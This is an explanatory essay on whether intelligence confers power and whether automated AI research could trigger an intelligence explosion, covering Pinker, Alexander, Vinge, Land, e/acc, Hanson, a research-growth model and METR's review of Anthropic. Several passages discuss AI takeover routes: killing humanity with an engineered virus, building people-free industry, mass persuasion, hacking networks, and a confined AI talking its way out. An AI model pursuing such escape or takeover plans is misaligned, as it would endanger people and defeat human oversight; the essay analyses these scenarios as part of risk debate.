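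The shared belief has also had practical effects. According to an essay in Palladium, risk advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by persuading people that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. The essay, published before the race with China became official rhetoric in Washington, predicted that governments would reach the same conclusion as the laboratories' founders and develop AI for military purposes.

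### Is intelligence one thing?

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has argued against the idea of intelligence as power for years. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he restated his case.

Pinker's first objection, which Alexander quotes in full in his reply, is that risk advocates treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says they draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that nobody, however clever, can know much about the world without observing it and doing experiments.

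Alexander answers that his argument requires no dubious philosophical claims. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human level. He reminds Pinker that Pinker doubted further progress around the time of GPT-2 in 2019, and again in 2022 and 2023, and that the next models solved the problems that had stumped their predecessors. Pinker has conceded part of this, admitting in his September letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report.

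Alexander then offers evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar factors in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering.

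That is good evidence that the abilities benchmarks measure rise together. But a statistical factor only summarises the tests that went into it. None of these tests measured whether a model could win an election or hold a coalition together, so the common factor could be real and still be weak evidence about power.

*On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because size is not a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long without being tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander uses the parody to argue that words like "big" and "smart" are clear in extreme cases even though they are ambiguous in close ones.

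The parody refutes the claim that nothing could be smarter than people overall. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence is power, because a blue whale is clearly bigger than a person but has no power over people. Another difficulty is the assumption that the steps between models are equal. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to the way Aschenbrenner ranks models by school age, from GPT-2 as a preschooler to GPT-4 as a smart high-school pupil, and then extends the line. The argument for a decisive advantage depends on how much more a model can do at each further step, which can't be inferred from a ranking of which model is ahead.

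Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI exterminates humanity in 2030, and with Alexander's estimates that the chance of such an extinction is between one in five and one in three. His position on intelligence has not changed. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, awards him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Pinker had used the same image in an earlier email exchange with Hanania, who published it as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. In that exchange, Hanania suggested that the fight over *g*, in which many people made poor objections to a sound concept, had primed the concept's defenders to imagine a single scale of intelligence for every species and machine.

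Pinker's point about observation is stronger than his point about quantity. Yudkowsky took the opposite view to an extreme in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, claiming that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might think of it as one hypothesis among many, but three frames could not show which was true. AI's most startling results so far have come in mathematics, where a proof requires no new facts about the world. With a new drug, researchers still have to give it to patients and wait to see whether they recover. Better reasoning would reduce the number of experiments needed, perhaps greatly, but nobody knows by how much.

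### Clever people and powerful people

Part of the disagreement comes from how people define intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as the ability to predict the world and steer it. Notes from the Circus points out that Bostrom uses the word for skill at finding means to an end. Definitions like these almost imply that a vastly intelligent being is powerful.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly do not have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. The broad definition makes it easy to argue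 that intelligence brings power, but it is an open question whether a model that excels at coding is intelligent in that sense. Today's models plainly have a lot of intelligence under the narrow definition, but it is harder to argue that this kind brings power, so an argument that switches definitions partway through will seem stronger than it is.

Dwarkesh thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which lead many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Intelligence matters more to whole societies than to the individuals in them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Dwarkesh therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect a single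 AI to outthink the world.

His readers made two good replies. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The world's rulers may not be its cleverest people, but nearly all of them are fairly intelligent, so comparing them with physicists understates how much intelligence matters. Another reader pointed out that an AI can copy itself and share what its copies learn, so it is already a collective. This reply also improves the gorilla analogy. A lone human on the savannah was not very powerful, and humans came to dominate other animals through large groups and accumulated knowledge, both of which AI could have.

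### Killing, governing and digging mines

Hanania, a political commentator, argued that each increase in intelligence adds less power than the one before. He considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which must overthrow the Chinese Communist Party to do so. He doubted that any amount of intelligence would let it predict so many people and institutions well enough to take power through ordinary politics. One of his readers agreed that skill at manipulating people seems only loosely related to IQ.

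The most important reply was that the AI would not need politics. Hanania quotes several readers who argued that killing everyone, or threatening to, is much easier than governing them, and most of them suggested an engineered virus. Another reader observed that a president who orders a nuclear strike does not need a model of the millions of people who will die. Hanania conceded this, writing that the complexity of society no longer seemed a useful way to approach the problem.

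He may have conceded too easily. An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations, make its chips and repair its data centres. One of the readers he quotes saw this and put competent humanoid robots before the virus in his plan. *AI 2027* also accounts for it. In the passage that Pinker quotes, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. So an AI that meant to survive would need an industrial economy that could run without people, and would have to spend some years building it while people watched and mostly cooperated. An AI indifferent to its own survival could skip that stage, so the danger it posed would be closer to a terrorist's than a conqueror's.

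The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related objection to the accelerationists' hopes, which is that intelligence alone does not dig mines or settle political conflicts. A new copper mine commonly takes more than a decade to open, and better ideas would shorten only some of the stages. Governments also often know what would help their citizens but fail to do it because somebody powerful would lose by it, and that person would still lose if the government had a cleverer adviser.

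People usually answer both men by pointing to AI's speed. One of Hanania's readers imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that one second feels like eleven days. He did not expect it to improve itself ever faster, because it would still have to build things at the normal pace, but he thought that persuading ten thousand people at once would be a power we have no defence against. If an AI can hack and persuade through a screen, Fukuyama's objection applies more to its power over nature than to its power over people. Researchers have tested AI's ability to do both.

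### Hacking and persuasion in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier comparison with a smaller computing budget, the average rose from fewer than two steps for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to nearly ten for Opus 4.6.

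The network had no human defenders and no active defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about attacks on well-defended systems. The result does show that a model can carry out a long plan with many dependent stages against a weak target, and many companies are weakly defended. An attacker who controls a network gains money, secrets and the ability to cause damage, but much less power to command, because the owners can disconnect the machines once they notice.

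Persuasion is closer to what Dwarkesh means by power. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI persuaded people more than the debaters did, and it was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result matters more because it shows people acting, and people often agree with an argument without acting on it.

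It is less clear that intelligence explains such results. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions up to 27 per cent. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. As Pinker would expect, their persuasiveness looks more like a trained skill than a by-product of superior intelligence.

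Outside a test, though, the power that persuasive skill gives depends less on where the skill comes from than on how many people it can reach. A model can hold millions of conversations at once, while a champion debater can talk to only one audience at a time. An AI seeking authority would still have to keep people's loyalty after they learned it was an AI, and its rivals could use AI to argue back.

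## How did both camps come to expect an intelligence explosion?

The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, is older than either camp. Risk advocates took it from the statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Accelerationists took it partly from Good and Vinge and partly from Nick Land's philosophy of capitalism.

### Good and Vinge

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage "take control" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mechanism, an intelligence explosion, came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good described it in 1959 and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

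Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He also concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

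Good's argument has a gap because he did not say how large each improvement would be. Suppose the second machine is 50 per cent better than the first, the third is 25 per cent better than the second, and the gains keep halving. The machines would improve forever, but none would ever be two and a half times as good as the first.

Both camps can trace their ideas to Good. His condition that the machine be docile is an early statement of the alignment problem, but his paper opens with a sentence accelerationists could endorse: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good had doubts by 1998, when he wrote that "survival" should perhaps be replaced by "extinction", since competition between countries would make it impossible to keep machines from taking over.

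Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had by then made the same point about competition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, networks, people closely linked to machines, or biology. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there. He wrote that Good's machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

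Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen even if every government feared it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. He also doubted that safety rules built into the machine would help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He expected confinement to fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out.

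Accelerationists still use this argument against a pause, but it is weaker than Vinge made it sound, because it assumes that a rival can continue despite the ban. Today's largest models require huge data centres and chips that few companies can make, so a treaty would be easier to police than he had reason to expect in 1993. Vinge also thought people could have some influence over the outcome. He compared them to someone who starts an avalanche and may still choose where it starts, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He also described how the singularity might never come. If engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, progress would level off, leaving very powerful computers that never "woke up".

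### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky found the idea in a library copy of Vinge's novella *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls reading a sentence about a point where extrapolation breaks down and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, at 17, he announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list. The essay offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

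It begins with computing speed doubling every two years, then has AIs running on those computers take over the research. Suppose their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would prevent that, and even modest delays change the result. If each doubling includes six months of building factories and waiting for experiments, which faster thinking can't shorten, no doubling can take less than six months. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the growth rate would level off.

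People on both sides read Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001). In 2023 George Hotz, a programmer who argued against Yudkowsky's fears in a public debate that summer, listed it among five links that had shaped how he thinks.

*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) was still a plan for reaching the singularity, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build the AI themselves. His autobiographical essays from 2008 describe what changed his mind. As a teenager he had assumed that a superintelligence would discover what was truly right and then do it. If nothing was truly right, he reasoned, then what happened did not matter, so there was no reason to hesitate.

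In the years after 2000 he gave up that assumption. He came to think that an AI could know what people value without wanting to bring it about, and that it would pursue whatever goals resulted from how it was built, however intelligent it became. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, including the energy and material that keep people alive. An intelligence explosion would also leave no time to correct a mistake in the AI's goals. He now saw the explosion he had wanted to hasten as the main danger, although his picture of how it would happen had hardly changed.

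Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularised a gentler version of the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated from past trends to predict that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. After ten doublings, progress in the last decade of a century would be about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and the whole century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the starting rate. He expects people to keep up by merging with their machines along the way.

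LessWrong's reference page gives Yudkowsky's division of these views into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Yudkowsky placed himself in Good's school and wrote that his kind of singularity has little to do with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The difference matters for policy because someone who trusts Kurzweil's curve can expect decades of warning, while the feedback loop Good described might start abruptly in one laboratory.

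### Land's runaway economy

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, opens his essay "Meltdown" (1994) with a story in which "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". "Technocapital" is technology and capital treated as one thing, because profits pay for machines and machines bring in profits. In Land's story, this loop begins with Renaissance trade and ocean navigation, then reinforces itself and breaks down social order as it grows. Eventually markets learn to manufacture intelligence, and politics "tries to get a grip". According to Epoch Magazine, Land sees trade, empire and law as surface effects and thinks history is really driven by economic and technical systems amplifying each other.

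Twenty years later, in "Teleoplexy", he put this in the language of cybernetics, the study of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too hot. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker produces positive feedback, and the sound grows into a howl. Land thinks modern capitalism runs on positive feedback, which governments only weakly counteract. In his account, people first use money and machines for their own ends, but competition forces firms to reinvest, until growth serves mainly to produce more growth. The economy then behaves as if it had a purpose, though nobody gave it one. His title combines "teleology", the study of purposes, with "complexity". Land thinks this process becomes AI when it can direct itself, so he treats capitalism and AI as the same thing.

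In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that nobody can steer acceleration, and he describes the basic phenomenon as "a brake failure". In his account, society needs time to debate and decide, but acceleration keeps reducing the time available, and by the time a public conversation about it starts, it is already too late.

Land offers little evidence that the loop is accelerating. Urbanomic's *Editors' Introduction* to his collected writings summarizes him as saying the loop would reach "infinite density" in 2012, which did not happen. Growth in world output did speed up enormously between the Renaissance and the middle of the twentieth century, as he would predict, but it has slowed since the early 1970s. A believer could answer that the loop needed AI to get going again. If so, the argument depends on AI, because capitalism alone is not enough to keep the loop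 accelerating.

### What e/acc kept

Verdon and bayeslord took over Land's vocabulary but removed most of the dread. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they kept his view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, his doubts about control from above and his indifference to whether the future is biological. Land's "Meltdown" describes a death toll that rises through a series of world wars, and d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes its best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". By contrast, in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a conversation with Andreessen in March 2023, the founders of e/acc called the same process a net good and wanted to keep the "techno-capital machine" out of the hands of "a few hall monitors". They also turned Land's description into a programme by asking people to help along a process that, in his account, needs no volunteers.

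*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* explains less about an explosion than the name "technocapital singularity" suggests. It describes the singularity as the "asymptotic limit" of adaptation, but a curve can approach such a limit forever without a sudden break. Yudkowsky's four-year sum describes a different kind of curve. The *Notes* also rely on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness. The theorem supports letting many competitors try different things, but it doesn't imply that adaptation speeds up. Selection uses up variance as the fitter types crowd out the rest, so adaptation slows down unless new variation keeps arriving.

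Verdon was more explicit in a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. He still calls himself "Landian" and thinks capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. But he described both AGI and the singularity as a "coordinate singularity", a term from the physics of black holes. In the usual coordinates for a simple black hole, a term in the formula for distance becomes infinite at the horizon. This infinity comes from the choice of coordinates, and a traveller falling through the horizon notices nothing special there.

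Verdon thinks human-level intelligence looks like a break in progress because people chart intelligence along the dimensions of their own minds, which makes the point where AI passes them seem unique. He thinks progress is smooth when seen from inside the process. After human level, he expects AI to master the physical world (which would make robots useful), then biology, and then matter at the quantum scale.

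Verdon's comparison to a black hole is less comforting than he intends. A traveller who notices nothing when crossing the horizon still can't get back out, and a real singularity lies at the centre. He mentions both facts, calling the horizon the point of no return and the centre "a different story".

He does not expect an overnight explosion. In his view, people who did expect one misunderstood optimisation and the thermodynamic limits of computing. He thinks AI may follow an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off for a while, because there are only so many nuclear reactors that anyone can build to power the chips. New kinds of hardware would then start another climb. (His own company makes such hardware, and he admits the bias.)

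The energy argument is strong against an overnight takeoff but weaker against one that takes a few years. Verdon says that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts and guesses that a model like Claude Mythos needs perhaps a megawatt. If his guess is right, AI could become 50,000 times more efficient before it matches biology, and AI researchers might find part of that improvement in software, without building any reactors. So Verdon expects no break at human level but expects AI to go far beyond it, and he calls a huge gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger.

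### Three versions compared

| | Yudkowsky | Land | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves itself? | An AI system that redesigns itself or its successors | Markets and machines as a single process | Civilisation as a whole, through competition, with AI as its newest part |
| Can anyone steer it? | Only in advance, by giving the AI the right goals | No | Not from the top, though people can speed it up or hold it back |
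| What stops it? | A ban before it starts, or physical limits far above human level | Nothing that people can still do in time | Shortages of power and hardware for a while, or central control |
| What becomes of humans? | They die, unless someone solves alignment first | They disappear | Some stay biological and improve their genes, some merge with machines, and purely synthetic minds live alongside them |

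On the fate of humans, Land is closer to Yudkowsky than to the movement that borrowed Land's vocabulary. Science and Culture quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who writes that Land has no interest in preserving any human populations and finds the prospect of losing them joyous. Verdon's position is less settled. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that the world is far more steerable than people think and that "doomers" could bring about a totalitarian world government. He reconciles these claims with "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for an idea that makes itself come true. He says people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely, and he credits them with inspiring the laboratories' founders. If beliefs have that much influence, the future depends heavily on human choices, and a movement for a pause might also succeed.

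Most of these differences start from what each person thinks is doing the improving. Asking for a halt makes sense if it is a single AI system, which has an owner and an off switch, at least at the beginning, but an economy has neither.

### One system or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky over this question. Both had joined a discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) wrote many of the posts selected from it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky's institute later published that exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is the imagined sound of an AI taking off.

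Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at making better tools that, with only some funding and a few years of private work, it could take over most of the world's industries. An investor should be sceptical. Real firms buy most of what they use from other firms, sell what they make, and leak ideas to competitors, so improvements spread and the whole economy grows together. Hanson thought AI would follow the same pattern.

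Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and tried to use its own tools to build better ones, but did not outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart improved the tools but not the brains that used them, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would improve the equivalent of the brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he later reduced the dispute to the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

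In a 2008 article, Hanson suggested that after the next great transition the world economy might double every week to month, compared with about every 15 years at the time. If it doubled every month, it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky both expected an explosion by ordinary standards, but in Hanson's version no single AI or company ends up with everything.

Hanson has so far been more accurate about the industry. Several companies have models of similar ability, sell access to them, and depend on outside investors and chipmakers. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the technology. He expected general learning methods to beat large stores of hand-entered knowledge, though he did not expect neural networks to be the method that won. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project that spent decades typing in facts. But Hanson's argument depends on companies continuing to trade their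 improvements. A company whose AI did most of its research might earn more by keeping its best model to itself, as UberTool planned to do, and its gains would reach everyone else much more slowly.

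## Could AI research speed itself up into an explosion?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how large the returns on self-improvement are. Economists' standard model of research expresses this as a single number, the return to research. This number is missing from Good's argument, and it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. People still disagree about its value.

### The growth model

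Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from each unit of computing power. Let E stand for research effort, which at first is the number of people working on better software. In the model, A grows like this:

growth rate of A = c × E × A^(−1/r)

The constant c only sets the units. Doubling E doubles the speed of progress. The last factor shrinks as A rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The return to research, r, sets how fast it shrinks. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies A by 2^r, which is about 2.4 if r is 1.25 but only 1.7 if r is 0.8.

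While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire, and A settles into growing r times as fast as E. Nothing explodes, even if r is high. But suppose AI takes over all of the research. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A is proportional to A × A^(−1/r) = A^(1 − 1/r)

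If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down, although A keeps rising. If r is exactly 1, A keeps doubling at regular intervals.

Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over takes six months. The table shows what follows for three values of r.

| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
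|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years | 70 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years | 9 months |

With r at 1.25, the second doubling takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. Even infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. The formula makes A infinite at that point, which is impossible, so some limit must take effect earlier. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest difference in r can change the time they take from three years to twelve.

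*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. The paper concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. But companies also gave their researchers far more computing power over the same years. If that increase caused some of the progress, the return to the researchers' own work was lower than the comparison suggests.

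### What could hold it back

Computing power is the most important limit, because researchers have to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and chips for experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort, but doubling only one raises it by a factor of about 1.4. If the number of chips is fixed, an r of 1.25 falls to about 0.63, and progress slows down instead of exploding. Better software offsets some of this by letting researchers run many experiments with less computing power. But testing an idea that only works in very large models still takes a very large experiment. When chips run short, growth in the model looks much like Verdon's S-curve.

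Some experiments take time however much a company spends. In the fastest case in the table, the fourteenth doubling would take less than a month, and companies usually need longer than that to train a large model. Data can also run short. AI can write practice problems whose answers a computer can check, but it can't find out whether customers will like a product by thinking harder.

Finally, people may still do some stages. If a tenth of the work has to go at human speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly.

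### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback loop has started comes from Anthropic. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

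METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

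That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic has sped up by less than 1.9 times.

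A single good model can also make progress look faster than it is. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that Anthropic's index gave speedups between 1.86 and 4.28 after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. The later, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. But Infobae notes METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any year that followed look faster by comparison.

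After ruling out faster growth in computation, METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part at the start. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

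AI mostly sped up Anthropic's research by assisting people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times.

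Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the basis for the 80 per cent guess. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the claim that matters most for an explosion, that AI caused the speedup, is the one readers most have to take on trust.

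### Anthropic's own estimates

From August onwards, Anthropic's published estimates were more cautious than METR's. The company's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than double. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were now too easy to measure further gains. Anthropic was less confident still in the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

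According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, later gave about 1.7. Neither figure amounts to a sustained doubling, but both are close to METR's 1.9, which is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The sources therefore disagree less about the trend than the headlines suggest.

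The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. The policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time they reach the threshold. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

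The two measurements also use different baselines. METR compared the past year with the 19 months before it, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If those 19 months were slow, Anthropic could be progressing at twice METR's baseline rate and still be below its own threshold.

### How much of the research AI does

Other measures cover work inside the companies, and their results vary widely. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

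METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold figure would imply for total research output if the code were as good as before. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, then under a standard economic formula, total output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every model METR tried gave a factor of more than 2.

Anthropic's staff estimate a larger gain. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as a company's pace. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reports that in its trial of early-2025 tools, developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they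 used AI, although they believed it had saved them time. METR thinks newer tools do speed developers up, but its later trial gave only weak evidence of how much, partly because its lower pay attracted different people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes people as a core part of the research loop.

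OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. A team that would rather be six people with agents than ten without them is getting at least two thirds more out of each person. That is a large gain, but far less than twelvefold. It is hard to believe both surveys' results, even though they covered different companies and different models, and a manager may be reluctant to give up colleagues whatever the team gets in return.

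### The case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, who had found a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work at OpenAI and Google, argued in September 2026 that no explosion was imminent. The economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, published the argument and later summarised it. Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability would produce a smaller speedup than the last, and that faster progress would require exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. In a follow-up, he argued that large groups of AI agents working together are less effective than many people believe.

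METR's report is evidence against Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating, at least at Anthropic. But the best score on Epoch's public index kept rising at about the same pace through September. Anthropic's unreleased models explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that a company catching up with its rivals, or overtaking them, can improve faster than the frontier. The report doesn't refute Naam's argument about diminishing returns, because one faster year doesn't show that the next will be faster again.

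The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated. According to Noahpinion, they show that each unit of progress has also taken more resources than the last, and conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find at every value of r. Even when r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last, but growth speeds up because the supply of AI researchers rises even faster. To rule out an explosion, Garicano and Imas would have to show that the resources needed for progress grow faster than AI's ability to supply them.

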